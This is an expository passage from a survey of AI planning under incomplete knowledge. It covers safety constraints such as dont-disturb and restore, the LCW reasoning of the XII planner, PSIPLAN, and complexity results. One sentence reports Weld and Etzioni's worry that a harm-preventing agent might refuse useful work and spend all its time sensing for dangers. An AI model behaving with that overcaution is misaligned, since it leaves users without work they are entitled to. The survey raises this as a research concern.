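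Golden (1999) argues in *Acting on information*, a later paper on agents that process data, that every information goal needs a time, since a question about a changeable fact is incomplete without one. In the paper's notation, A → B means that if A is true before the plan, B must be true after it. Golden's example is a request for a list of everyone who has sent the user a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line, so that the user can block them. An agent that deletes those messages first must still list their senders, because A refers to the mailbox as it was at the start. But the agent could satisfy the request by listing everyone who has ever written to the user. To exclude this, Golden adds a strict version of the arrow, which requires the list to contain the senders of the "MAKE MONEY FAST" messages and nobody else.

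For the pump, *satisfy* applies only to the last moment and *initially* only to the first, so neither rules out a leak in between. *hands-off(Leak)* does if the floor is dry at the start, because it forbids the robot from changing Leak. It also forbids the robot from mopping up a puddle that was already there, though most users would not mind if it did.

### Do not disturb, and put back

A more flexible pair of requirements comes from Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm through inaction. They wanted something that a planner could check, and they proposed two constraints for a plan with n actions:

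- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true at the start, C must be true after every action from the first to the nth.
- **restore(C):** if C is true at the start, C must be true after the nth action, unless the user's goal requires C to be false.

When C contains variables, the rule applies to each instance separately. If C states that all of somebody's files are private and one of them is already public, the agent needn't protect that one, but it must not expose any of the others.

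When C is ¬Leak, the constraints distinguish the two ways of keeping the floor dry. The plan *pump*, *mop* satisfies restore(¬Leak) in both worlds but violates dont-disturb(¬Leak) in the cracked world, where the floor is wet after the first action. The plan *replaceSeal*, *pump* satisfies both constraints.

The two also differ in priority. The agent must refuse a request that it can't carry out without violating a dont-disturb constraint, but the user's orders take priority over a restore constraint. Weld and Etzioni compare restore constraints with hanging up the phone or closing a drawer, which nobody would want an agent to treat as more important than its job.

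Their main example is an agent that has to free disk space and must not delete a file unless a copy exists on tape. The constraint is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting paper.tex threatens this one if the file has no backup. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four responses. It can dismiss the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false before the action. It can make another part of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape. If none of these works, it must leave the action out and look for another plan.

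The second response suits the pump, because pumping causes a leak only if the seal is cracked. To protect dont-disturb(¬Leak), the planner adds the subgoal ¬Cracked before *pump*, and *replaceSeal* achieves it. For a restore constraint, the planner first finds a plan for the main goal and then adds clean-up goals for whatever the plan disturbs. If it knows that the seal is cracked, it plans *pump* and then appends *mop*.

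All of this assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Such an agent does not need a separate K, because it knows everything that is true at the start. A planner that merely treats its record as complete may not know everything that is true. Its record has no entry for Cracked, so it treats the subgoal ¬Cracked as already true and pumps.

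It is also not enough to drop the assumption and keep the definitions. Weld and Etzioni define the constraint by what the description of each state entails. If the initial description entails C, every later one must entail it too. When a description is incomplete, what it entails is what the robot knows. The pump robot knows at the start that the floor is dry, so it must still know this after *pump*, and the constraint correctly rules that plan out. But if the robot has just arrived and hasn't looked at the floor, the initial description doesn't entail ¬Leak, and the constraint doesn't stop the robot from flooding a dry floor. The designer can fix this by applying the constraint to each possible world separately, so that in any world where the floor starts dry, it must stay dry.

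Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to weaken the assumption of complete information. They also note that an agent responsible for preventing others from causing harm, with an incomplete picture of the world, might turn down useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) list safety and tidiness among the qualities their software agent ought to have, but say that they have not yet implemented them.

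### A fluent that remembers

"A leak was avoided" is a claim about everything that has happened since the start. A situation contains that history, but a planner usually works with states, which don't. The designer can supply the missing memory with one more fluent. Let EverLeak be true if water has been on the floor at any point so far:

EverLeak(do(a, s)) ≡ EverLeak(s) ∨ Leak(do(a, s))

This says what is wanted, but it is not yet a successor state axiom, because the right-hand side mentions the situation after the action. Substituting the axiom for Leak removes that reference:

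EverLeak(do(a, s)) ≡ EverLeak(s) ∨ (a = pump ∧ Cracked(s)) ∨ (Leak(s) ∧ a ≠ mop)

The last part is redundant as long as EverLeak starts out true wherever Leak does, since any water now on the floor has already made EverLeak true. What remains is:

EverLeak(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = pump ∧ Cracked(s)) ∨ EverLeak(s)

This has Reiter's form without the γ⁻ term, because no action makes EverLeak false again. The floor is dry at the start, so the robot initially knows ¬EverLeak.

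To see what the fluent adds, suppose the robot pumps, mops and then replaces the seal.

| At the end | Seal sound at the start | Seal cracked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked | false | false |
| Leak | false | false |
| Pumped | true | true |
| EverLeak | false | true |

Without the last row, the two columns are identical, so the belief state shrinks to a single state and a planner would conclude that the robot knows everything. With the last row, two states are still possible, and the robot doesn't know whether there was a leak.

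Regression gives the same result. Mopping doesn't appear in the axiom for EverLeak, so the goal K¬EverLeak after *pump*, *mop* reduces to the same condition as after *pump* alone, which is Knows(¬Cracked ∧ ¬EverLeak) at the start. The robot doesn't know ¬Cracked, so the plan fails even if the seal is sound.

The next table compares eight plans. "If sound" means that the plan achieves the goal only if the seal was sound at the start.

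| Plan | K¬Leak at the end | K¬EverLeak at the end |
|---|---|---|
| pump | never | never |
| pump, mop | always | never |
| pump, mop, checkFloor | always | never |
| pump, mop, checkSeal | always | if sound |
| pump, checkFloor | if sound | if sound |
| pump, checkFloor; if wet, mop | always | if sound |
| replaceSeal, pump | always | always |
| checkSeal; if cracked, replaceSeal; then pump | always | always |

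Only the last two plans guarantee K¬EverLeak, and both prevent the leak. Any plan that guarantees this goal must end with EverLeak false in every world, so the robot can pump only when it has ruled out a cracked seal and therefore knows ¬Cracked. The previous section treated this requirement as a knowledge precondition that the designer could attach to *pump*. With K¬EverLeak as the goal, the designer doesn't have to write it, because any plan that guarantees the goal already satisfies it.

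The designer also has to choose when the memory starts. If EverLeak covers water spilled before the robot arrived, it is true from the beginning and no plan can achieve the goal. Usually the user means that the robot should cause no new leak. The designer can then make EverLeak false at the start, even if the floor is wet, and keep the short version of the axiom, which makes the fluent true only when the robot pumps with a cracked seal. The constraint dont-disturb(¬Leak) does not prevent new leaks if the floor is wet at the start. It then requires nothing for the rest of the plan, so the robot may mop the floor and flood it again.

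Finally, the fluent can record only what the model represents. In the pump model, *pump* is a single step. Suppose water escaped during a run and drained away before the run ended. If the designer had described only the state of the floor afterwards, Leak would not record the escape, and so neither would EverLeak.

### The timing of a check

Two plans in the table contain the same three actions in a different order. After *pump*, *checkFloor*, *mop*, the robot knows whether there was a leak. After *pump*, *mop*, *checkFloor*, it doesn't. The sensing rule explains the difference. If *checkFloor* finds a dry floor, the robot learns ¬EverLeak only if it already knew this:

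¬Leak ⊃ ¬EverLeak

In words, if the floor is dry now, it has been dry all along. The robot knows this immediately after pumping, because nothing has happened since that could have dried the floor. Once it has mopped, a dry floor may have been dry all along, or it may have been wet before the mopping.

Evidence can also disappear without the robot doing anything. If puddles evaporate overnight, the robot can't tell from a morning check whether there was a puddle the previous evening. If the robot pumps several times and mops after each run, it needs to check after every run, before mopping. A single check at the end covers only the last run, and only if it comes before the last mopping.

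It can be better to look at something that keeps a trace. A cracked seal doesn't repair itself, so a sound seal has been sound ever since the robot last replaced it. This is why *checkSeal* still works after mopping, and why one check covers every run since the last replacement. If running the pump could itself crack a sound seal, a check before the run would no longer establish that the run was dry, because the seal might fail halfway through. Finding the seal sound afterwards would still establish this, but if the seal was cracked, the robot couldn't tell when it failed or how many of the runs leaked.

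The designer can also add a trace to the world. Suppose a paper strip on the floor turns red when it first gets wet and never turns back. For an action *checkStrip*, the definition of the sensing result is:

SF(checkStrip, s) ≡ EverLeak(s)

The robot can now mop any number of times and look at the strip once, at the end. The strip must be out of the robot's reach, because if the robot could replace it, a white strip would prove only that there had been no leak since the last replacement.

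### Goals over whole trajectories

EverLeak turns a requirement on every state in the plan into an ordinary goal about the last state. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 1998) instead lets the user state the requirement directly in a temporal logic, where "always ¬Leak" means that Leak is false in every state the plan passes through. The planner updates the formula as it adds each action. If Leak is false in the new state, "always ¬Leak" remains as the requirement on the rest of the plan. If Leak is true, the formula becomes false and the planner abandons that line of search. This makes EverLeak unnecessary, because the formula becomes false exactly when EverLeak would become true.

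PDDL3, the version of the standard planning language that Gerevini and Long designed for the 2006 planning competition, includes a small set of such requirements. The one for the pump is:

```
(:constraints (always (not (leak))))
```

This rules out *pump*, *mop* when the planner knows that the seal is cracked, but it doesn't help when the planner doesn't know whether the seal is cracked. Under the closed-world assumption, a planner with no entry for Cracked calculates that the floor stays dry throughout, and it returns *pump*, as it did for the simple goal. Requiring a condition to hold throughout the plan is separate from requiring the agent to know that it held, and a designer may need to specify both.

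Claßen and Lakemeyer use a related operator, □, in the logic ES. The formula □¬Leak means that ¬Leak is true after any sequence of actions, including the empty one. It describes what could happen from now on, whereas EverLeak describes what has already happened. The robot can't establish □¬Leak by mopping. It knows □¬Leak once it has replaced the seal on a dry floor, because no action in the model can crack the new seal.

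When the agent can't see everything, the order of "know" and "always" matters. Suppose the seal is sound and the robot performs *pump* and then *checkFloor*. At the end, it knows that there was never a leak, so K¬EverLeak is true. The stronger goal "always K¬Leak" requires the robot to know at every moment that there is no leak at that moment. This goal is false because the robot didn't know whether the floor was wet between the two actions. An agent with perfect recall that achieves the stronger goal also achieves K¬EverLeak, since it can combine what it knew at each step.

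A user who will read a report the next day needs only K¬EverLeak. Somebody standing next to the pump may need the stronger goal, because it doesn't help them if the robot finds out later. *A Framework for Planning with Extended Goals under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) provides a goal language that combines temporal operators with a knowledge operator, so the user can choose between the two goals.

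For guaranteed plans, it again makes no difference whether the goal is ¬X or K¬X, because the argument that a strong plan for ¬X also achieves K¬X applies at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi (2016), in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, can therefore leave knowledge out of the goal. They look for a strategy that depends only on what the agent observes and satisfies a temporal formula whatever the hidden facts are. For "Pumped, and always ¬Leak", such a strategy must replace or check the seal before the first run.

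## Knowing that there is no X anywhere

The pump robot has one floor to keep dry, and it knows which floor that is. A robot that looks after a whole building may have to know that no floor in it is wet, without having a list of the rooms. Software agents get requests like this all the time. Suppose an agent on a Unix computer has to know that no file in the directory /tex is unprotected, where a protected file is one that nobody can overwrite. As a formula, the goal is:

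K¬∃f (In(f, /tex) ∧ ¬Protected(f))

The position of K matters here too. The goal ¬∃f K(In(f, /tex) ∧ ¬Protected(f)) requires only that there be no file the agent knows to be in /tex and unprotected, so an agent that had never opened the directory would satisfy it.

The closed-world assumption makes the goal trivial. An empty record contains no unprotected file, so the planner reports success before it has done anything. Inspecting files one at a time avoids this mistake but isn't enough. Suppose the agent has looked at paper.tex and proofs.tex and found both protected. There may be a third file that it has never heard of, and to rule that out it needs a piece of knowledge that no inspection of a single file provides:

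K∀f (In(f, /tex) ⊃ f = paper.tex ∨ f = proofs.tex)

The agent can't store this knowledge as a list of all the files that are not in /tex, because the possible names are endless. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) describes the same difficulty for a warehouse robot that may lift only boxes without fragile contents. The robot can't list the boxes that are safe to lift if it doesn't know which boxes it will encounter. Listing the possible worlds is also impractical. *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (Shaked and Weld, 2003) rules out explicit belief states when a single state is as complex as a Unix file system.

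### A record of where the record is complete

XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"), the planner that Golden and colleagues built in 1994, solves this with two databases. One holds individual facts, each marked true or false. The other holds statements of the form LCW(Φ), short for *local closed-world information*. LCW(Φ) means that the fact database contains every true instance of Φ. For example, LCW(In(f, /tex)) means that the fact database lists every file in /tex.

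When XII needs to know whether a fact is true, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the fact is in the fact database, the answer is the value stored there, true or false.
2. If it isn't, XII checks whether the LCW statements cover it. If they do, the answer is false.
3. Otherwise, the answer is unknown.

Suppose both databases are empty and the agent runs `ls -a` in /tex to list every file there. The `-a` is essential because plain `ls` leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. The output lists two files, paper.tex and proofs.tex. The agent adds two facts, In(paper.tex, /tex) and In(proofs.tex, /tex), and one statement of completeness, LCW(In(f, /tex)). These additions change some of its answers.

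| Question | Before `ls -a` | After `ls -a` |
|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | unknown | true |
| Is foo in /tex? | unknown | false |
| Is foo in /papers? | unknown | unknown |
| Is paper.tex protected? | unknown | unknown |

The fact database has no entry for foo before or after the listing. The answer changes only because the agent now knows that if foo were in /tex, the database would contain it. If the agent had come across paper.tex and proofs.tex separately, the fact database would be the same, but the answer for foo would still be unknown. This is negation as failure, restricted to a class of facts for which the agent knows its database is complete, and it is the same inference as the one from a dry drain to a dry floor.

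To reach the original goal, the agent also needs the files' permissions, which it can get from a longer form of the listing. It then has LCW(In(f, /tex) ∧ ¬Protected(f)), so if the fact database contains no unprotected file in /tex, the agent knows that there isn't one.

XII derives the LCW statements for each action from the action's description and from rules about which properties have a single value, so designers don't have to write them by hand. For example, the command `wc paper.tex` counts the words in a file. If the count is 42, XII stores that number and also records that its information about the file's word count is complete, since a file has only one word count. It can then infer that the count isn't 43.

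### Acting on every member of the class

If the user wants all the files protected, and not just a report, XII has two basic methods. The more direct one uses an action that affects everything in the class. For example, XII can run `chmod g+r *` to make every file in a directory readable by a group of users, without knowing which files are there or whether there are any. This method applies forcing to a whole class, and it depends on the action being described correctly. In a standard Unix shell, the asterisk doesn't match names that begin with a dot, so a designer who describes this command as affecting every file gives the planner a false guarantee.

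The other method is to obtain LCW first and then deal with the files one by one. To print everything in /papers, XII runs `ls -a`, plans a print command for each file it finds, and carries out those commands. If the directory is empty, XII doesn't need to do anything more.

A contingent plan doesn't suit this job, because it would need a branch for every possible listing. Babaian's *Hypothetical Planning* gives the example of an agent that must remove all fragile objects from a room it has never seen. The agent can't sensibly plan to remove particular objects yet, so it first identifies what is in the room. If the room is empty, the goal is already satisfied. Otherwise, the agent can either remove everything, which needs no further information, or check which objects are marked fragile and remove only those.

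### Losing completeness and protecting it

Observing something can add LCW but never destroy it. Actions that change the world can do both. Suppose the agent knows the length of every file in /papers and hasn't yet used that information. Golden and colleagues distinguish two ways in which another step in the plan could spoil it:

- *Information loss.* The step makes a value unknown, as compressing myfile.txt does to its length.
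- *Domain growth.* The step adds a member to the class. If the agent moves xii.tex into /papers, it may not know how long that file is.

Moving a file out of /papers does no harm, since the agent still knows the lengths of all the files that remain.

XII protects the information by recording which step supplies it and which step needs it. If a third step could come between them and spoil the information, the planner can reorder the steps so that the harmful one comes before the listing or after the information has been used. If the harmful effect is conditional, the planner can make the condition false. It can also make sure that the affected file is outside the class, which Golden and colleagues call *shrinking*. For example, compressing myfile.txt is harmless if that file isn't in /papers. For a new member, the planner can also find out what is missing, here the length of xii.tex, which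 is called *enlarging*.

The direct method needs protection too. If the agent has made all the files in /tex readable and a later step creates new.tex, the planner has to ensure that new.tex is readable or that it isn't in /tex.

XII can protect LCW only from its own actions. The planner assumes that its information is correct and that no hidden outside event makes it false. In practice, the world must change more slowly than the agent plans and acts. Suppose a colleague saves an unprotected file, draft.tex, in /tex just after the agent has listed the directory. The LCW statement is now false, and an agent that needs to know whether draft.tex is in /tex will conclude that it isn't. Before the listing, it would have treated the matter as unknown. The software agent that used XII partly remedied this by giving the entries in both databases expiry times and by recovering from errors that wrong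 information caused.

### Not looking twice

LCW also solves a problem that arises when planners drop the closed-world assumption. When a planner fails to find something, it backtracks and tries every other way of looking. Golden and colleagues imagine an agent searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds nothing. Unless it knows that the airline has given it a complete list, it will go on to call travel agents, perhaps calling the same one several times because several directories list it. Each call may also need preparation, so the wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of the information-gathering plan.

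XII follows the rule that an agent with LCW on a goal should neither plan nor perform any observation to support that goal. It first applies the rule when collecting the actions that might help, so it also avoids planning the preparations for redundant observations. It applies the rule again whenever it gains new LCW or a variable gets a definite value. The variable's value matters because the agent may have complete information about /tex but not about directories in general. XII checks once more just before executing an observation, and if the observation is redundant, it takes the answer from the fact database.

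A rule against looking again is safe only if the assumption about outside changes holds. After the colleague has saved draft.tex, another listing would reveal the mistake, but the rule forbids one until the entry expires.

To measure the benefit, Golden and colleagues connected XII to the Unix software agent that Etzioni and Weld describe, and ran the agent on two sets of problems, both with and without LCW. The problems were file searches, such as finding a file of more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem", and requests to move files. Both databases were empty at the start of each run, but the agent kept what it learned from one problem to the next. It had up to 100 seconds of processor time per problem.

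| Problem set | LCW | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds | Unfinished problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | with | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| | without | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | with | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| | without | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

In a typical file search without LCW, the agent made 16 redundant calls to `ls` and 6 to `pwd`, the command that prints the current directory. With LCW, it made no redundant observations.

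The gain was much larger in the set that included unsolvable problems. With LCW, the agent could establish that the file it wanted didn't exist and stop. Without it, the agent kept looking in case another observation helped. The eight unfinished problems probably account for about 800 of the 966 seconds, and the search would have gone on longer without the time limit. The time saving is less certain for solvable problems. If the 160 seconds include 100 spent on the unfinished problem, the other 13 took about 60 seconds without LCW, while the whole set took 94 seconds with it. Golden and colleagues put the overhead of maintaining the LCW database at less than 15% per plan examined.

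This is a small experiment on one kind of task, and Golden and colleagues call for much more experimentation. Shaked and Weld later wrote that XII and its successor PUCCINI needed search rules written for each domain and did not scale well. The reduction in redundant observations is still convincing, because it follows directly from the rule.

### All except one

An LCW statement can't have exceptions. Babaian and Schmolze give the example of a robot that knows that a vase is the only fragile item in box B. The robot then moves a cup into B without knowing whether the cup is fragile. "I know of every fragile item in B" is no longer true, so the robot has to delete that statement. It then loses the knowledge that nothing in B besides the vase and the cup is fragile, even though moving the cup didn't change that. Checking the cup would have saved the statement, but the robot may have no way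 to check it, or the check may take too many resources.

Their alternative is PSIPLAN, which they had introduced in an earlier paper (Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*). It stores negative knowledge as general statements with a list of exceptions, called *ψ-forms*. For a warehouse in which only the box named FragileStuff may contain fragile goods, the ψ-form is:

[¬Box(c) ∨ ¬In(g, c) ∨ ¬Fragile(g) except c = FragileStuff]

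The robot knows that no box other than FragileStuff contains anything fragile. If somebody brings in Box10 with unknown contents, the robot adds Box10 to the exceptions and keeps the rest. It can still lift Box5, because it knows that Box5 contains nothing fragile.

The agent must update these statements carefully when it moves a file. In an example from the 2000 paper, an agent knows that no directory except /img contains a postscript file, apart from a.ps. It follows that either the file fig is not in /tex or fig is not a postscript file. This is true because fig is in /img; the agent doesn't know fig's format. Now the agent moves fig to /tex. If it kept the "either–or" statement, it would conclude that fig is not a postscript file, without having checked. PSIPLAN therefore deletes every such statement that followed from fig's absence from /tex, and makes fig an exception to the original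 statement.

The agent can also use exceptions to work out what it still has to find out. Suppose a robot must identify all containers of fragile goods that are going to Boston. It knows that container B has fragile goods, that C may have some, that no other container has any, and that C is going to Chicago. It only needs to check where B is going. It doesn't have to open C, because C isn't going to Boston.

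Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, present an inference method that derives everything the method behind XII can and is also complete, meaning that it misses no valid conclusion. Database researchers had a similar problem with tables that are complete for some purposes and not for others. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* traces local versions of the closed-world assumption back to work by Motro in 1989. Levy's 1996 version can express exceptions much as ψ-forms do. But Babaian and Schmolze point out that it answers queries about a database that doesn't change, whereas a planner also has to keep its exceptions correct after every action.

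## How hard planning for knowledge is

A Unix file system has too many possible states for a planner to list, and the numbers become unmanageable with far fewer facts. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ states. Any non-empty set of these states can be a belief state, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 belief states.

| Facts | States | Non-empty belief states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the pump) | 8 | 255 |
| 4 (the pump with EverLeak) | 16 | 65,535 |
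| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,295 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A planner rarely visits more than a few of these. The pump robot starts with two possible states, and none of its actions increases that number.

Sensing adds a second kind of growth. Suppose a building has k pumps, each with a seal that may be faulty, and the robot checks every seal. There are 2ᵏ combinations of results, so a plan written as a tree can have 2ᵏ branches, or 1,024 for ten pumps. A tree this large is unnecessary here because the robot can finish with each pump before starting the next, but it is harder to avoid when a later action depends on the whole combination of results.

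### The worst case

Researchers compare kinds of planning by how much time or memory a program needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan exists. A *complexity class* is the set of all problems that a program can solve within a given limit on time or memory. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, for instance as n², with no limit on time. The shortest plan may have close to 2ⁿ steps, so the program may not have enough memory to write the plan down, but it can still find out whether one exists. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*,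 describes a method that tests whether one state can lead to another by trying every state as a midpoint and applying the same test to each half. The program halves the distance about n times and stores only one midpoint for each halving.

Simple actions don't make the problem much easier. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, cite Bylander's finding that planning is PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Nobody knows the exact complexity when the limit is one of each.

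Haslum and Jonsson (1999) proved in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. A planner can use the midpoint method again, but each midpoint is now a belief state, which can take 2ⁿ bits to record. Haslum and Jonsson also show that if a conformant plan exists, there is one with at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Any longer plan would return to an earlier belief state, and the planner could cut out the steps in between.

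A proof in Rintanen (2004), *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, shows why uncertainty makes planning so hard. It turns the operation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a planning problem. The tape is exponentially long, so a small planning problem can represent only a single cell, and the planner doesn't know which one. Each action in the plan amounts to a claim about the symbol that the machine is reading. If the claim is wrong for some cell, the plan fails from the initial state in which the problem represents that cell. A conformant plan has to work from every initial state, so it must be right about the whole tape.

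Rintanen's main result is that contingent planning is 2-EXP-complete if the agent can observe only some facts and its actions can have unpredictable outcomes. The time required can then grow as 2 to the power of an exponential. In the table, also from Rintanen, the agent may start in any of several states.

| What the agent can observe | Predictable actions | Unpredictable actions |
|---|---|---|
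| everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| some facts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Problems complete for EXP or for any of the larger classes in the table provably have no polynomial-time solution. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution either, but nobody has proved it.

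### What uncertainty adds and what branching adds

A planner that is uncertain about the current state must work with belief states instead of states, which takes exponentially more memory. This raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXPSPACE, and from EXP to 2-EXP.

When actions have unpredictable outcomes, planning resembles a game against an opponent who picks the outcome of each action, so the plan needs a response to every possible outcome. This branching raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXP, and from EXPSPACE to 2-EXP.

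The pump problem has predictable actions and some sensing, so it belongs to the EXPSPACE case. For problems of this kind, adding sensors doesn't change the complexity class. Rintanen explains that when actions are predictable, each initial state follows exactly one branch of the plan. A plan for the pump therefore never needs more than two branches at once, one for the sound seal and one for the cracked seal. If actions are unpredictable, a single initial state can keep leading to new branches.

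Requiring the agent to know the outcome does not make planning harder, because ¬X and K¬X have the same strong plans. Lang and Zanuttini show that knowledge goals in general, including KwX and even goals of ignorance, add no difficulty either. Deciding whether there is a plan for such a goal is 2-EXP-complete, or EXPSPACE-complete without sensing. The difficulty comes from guaranteeing that the plan works in every possible world. A closed-world planner avoids it only because it considers a single world.

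The goal does affect the difficulty when the agent can only sense. The world then never changes, so repeating a check is pointless. For a goal such as KwX, an extra check does no harm, so the planner can assume that the agent performs every check and test whether the results always show whether X is true. Lang and Zanuttini prove that this problem is coNP-complete, which means that a "no" answer always has a short proof, namely a possible set of results that leaves X undecided. If the goal also requires the agent to remain ignorant of something, the agent has to choose its checks carefully and may have to change its choice after each result, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

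Probabilities can make planning harder still. Suppose a plan must succeed with a probability of at least 90% and the agent can't observe anything. Rintanen reports a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the problem is then *undecidable*, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether such a plan exists. There are infinitely many probability distributions over a finite set of states, and a longer plan may always improve the odds a little, so there is no length at which the planner can safely stop searching. If the plan must succeed with certainty, the planner has to track only which states are possible, and a finite set of states has finitely many subsets.

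### Short plans

These results allow for enormously long plans, which few users would want. Rintanen's tutorial suggests that real planning problems are often manageable because they have short plans and because it is easy to find a plan, though not the best one.

If plan length is polynomially bounded, classical planning is NP-complete. A program can guess a plan and quickly check that it works. For conformant planning, checking a guess against every initial state is hard, and the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. Lang and Zanuttini credit the result to 1999 work by Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo.

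In *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals* (2001), the same three researchers, Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo, studied goals about the whole course of a plan. They found that planning remains NP-complete with goals in linear temporal logic, such as "always ¬Leak". This fits the earlier observation that one extra fluent, EverLeak, can replace such a goal. Planning is PSPACE-complete with goals in branching-time logics, which can also refer to what might have happened on other paths.

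Finding an optimistic plan, which may succeed, is computationally much easier than finding a secure plan, which must succeed. For the language 𝒦, with a fixed number of steps, Eiter and colleagues prove that the first problem is NP-complete and the second is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, two levels higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A designer who wants a fast planner therefore has a reason to accept optimistic plans, even though a plan can qualify as optimistic just because the planner lacks the information that would rule out success.

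### Compact programs and the cost of running them

Lang and Zanuttini prove that knowledge-based programs can be much shorter than ordinary plans by constructing a small program that, with n facts, runs for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps and then stops. With five facts, that is more than four billion steps. An ordinary plan of similar size can't do the same, because its next action depends only on the state of the world and its current position in the plan. The number of such combinations is at most 2ⁿ times the size of the plan, so a longer run has to repeat one, and the plan could then loop forever. The knowledge-based program can run for longer because its next action can also depend on the agent's belief state.

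That result needs loops. For programs without loops, Lang and Zanuttini rely on a widely accepted assumption from complexity theory. They describe an agent that reads a logical formula through its sensors and must either set some switches to values that satisfy it or come to know that no values do. A short knowledge-based program can do this because tests such as "do I know that this switch must be off?" contain all the difficult reasoning. A short ordinary plan would have to solve the formula without that reasoning, which the assumption rules out.

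This compactness means more computation while the agent acts. Zanuttini and colleagues show that choosing the next step of a knowledge-based program can require several calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The number of calls grows only logarithmically, and they argue that modern solvers make this reasonable for many applications. An agent could save even more space by storing only the problem description and replanning before every action, but each action would then take as much computation as full contingent planning. Rintanen explains in a tutorial that choosing just the first action of a guaranteed plan is no easier than finding out whether such a plan exists.

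Someone also has to verify that a program achieves its goal. According to Lang and Zanuttini, this problem is in Π₂ᴾ for programs without loops. Π₂ᴾ is on the same level as Σ₂ᴾ, but its problems begin with "for every" instead of "there is". Here the question is whether every possible run ends with the goal achieved. With loops, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as conformant planning. A short program can therefore be hard to check even if it is easy to read.

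### When several agents reason about one another

Suppose messages sometimes get lost, and the robot must make sure that an operator in another building knows the floor is dry. The robot sends a message and it arrives, but the robot doesn't know that. The operator sends a confirmation, which also arrives. The robot now knows that the operator knows, but the operator doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

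*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) analyses a classic version of this problem. Two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The model starts with two possible worlds, and each delivered message adds another. After n messages, the generals have n levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, but they never reach *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

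A single agent has only finitely many belief states. With several agents, two worlds can agree on every fact and still differ in what one agent knows about another's knowledge, so the model can keep growing. One can write planning problems in which this growing model serves as a computer's memory. A planner that always gave the right answer could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible, so the general problem is undecidable.

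A planning problem can be decidable even if its model can grow without limit. Bolander and colleagues report that planning is decidable if the preconditions and effects of actions mention only facts about the world, not anybody's knowledge. The two generals' problem meets this condition. Planning is also decidable if no action can make the model larger.

Other cases depend on how deeply the preconditions nest statements about knowledge. "The operator knows that the floor is dry" has *modal depth* 1, and "the robot knows that the operator knows that the floor is dry" has depth 2. Planning was already known to be undecidable with preconditions of depth 2, even if actions change only what agents know, and with preconditions of depth 1 if actions can change facts about the world. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (April 2026), Achilleos proved that planning is also undecidable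 in the case Bolander and colleagues had left open, where preconditions have depth 1 and actions never change the world.

The proof uses a puzzle about dominoes, Post's correspondence problem. Each kind of domino has one string of symbols on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the player can use each kind any number of times. The player must lay a row with the same string along the top as along the bottom, and no program can decide for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists. Achilleos constructs a planning problem in which the first actions lay the dominoes by extending two chains of possible worlds, and later actions remove matching symbols from the ends of the chains. A plan succeeds only if it removes everything, so a successful plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

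This proof covers any problem with two or more agents. Among single-agent problems, it covers only some where the agent can fail to know something without knowing that it doesn't know it. Achilleos notes that planning remains decidable for a single agent that always knows what it doesn't know. The pump robot is such an agent, because Rajaratnam and colleagues require its accessibility relation to be Euclidean. A robot with the goal K¬Leak therefore needs only ordinary belief states. The harder theory becomes relevant when the goal or the preconditions refer to what the operator knows.

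### Three values instead of many worlds

Son and Baral reduce the computation needed to reason about knowledge with the *0-approximation*. The agent stores one value for each fact: true, false or unknown. For n facts, this gives 3ⁿ possible descriptions instead of 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 belief states. With five facts, that is 243 instead of about 4.3 billion. A fact becomes true or false only if the agent knows that the conditions for the change hold. If the change might occur but the agent doesn't know whether its conditions hold, the fact becomes unknown.

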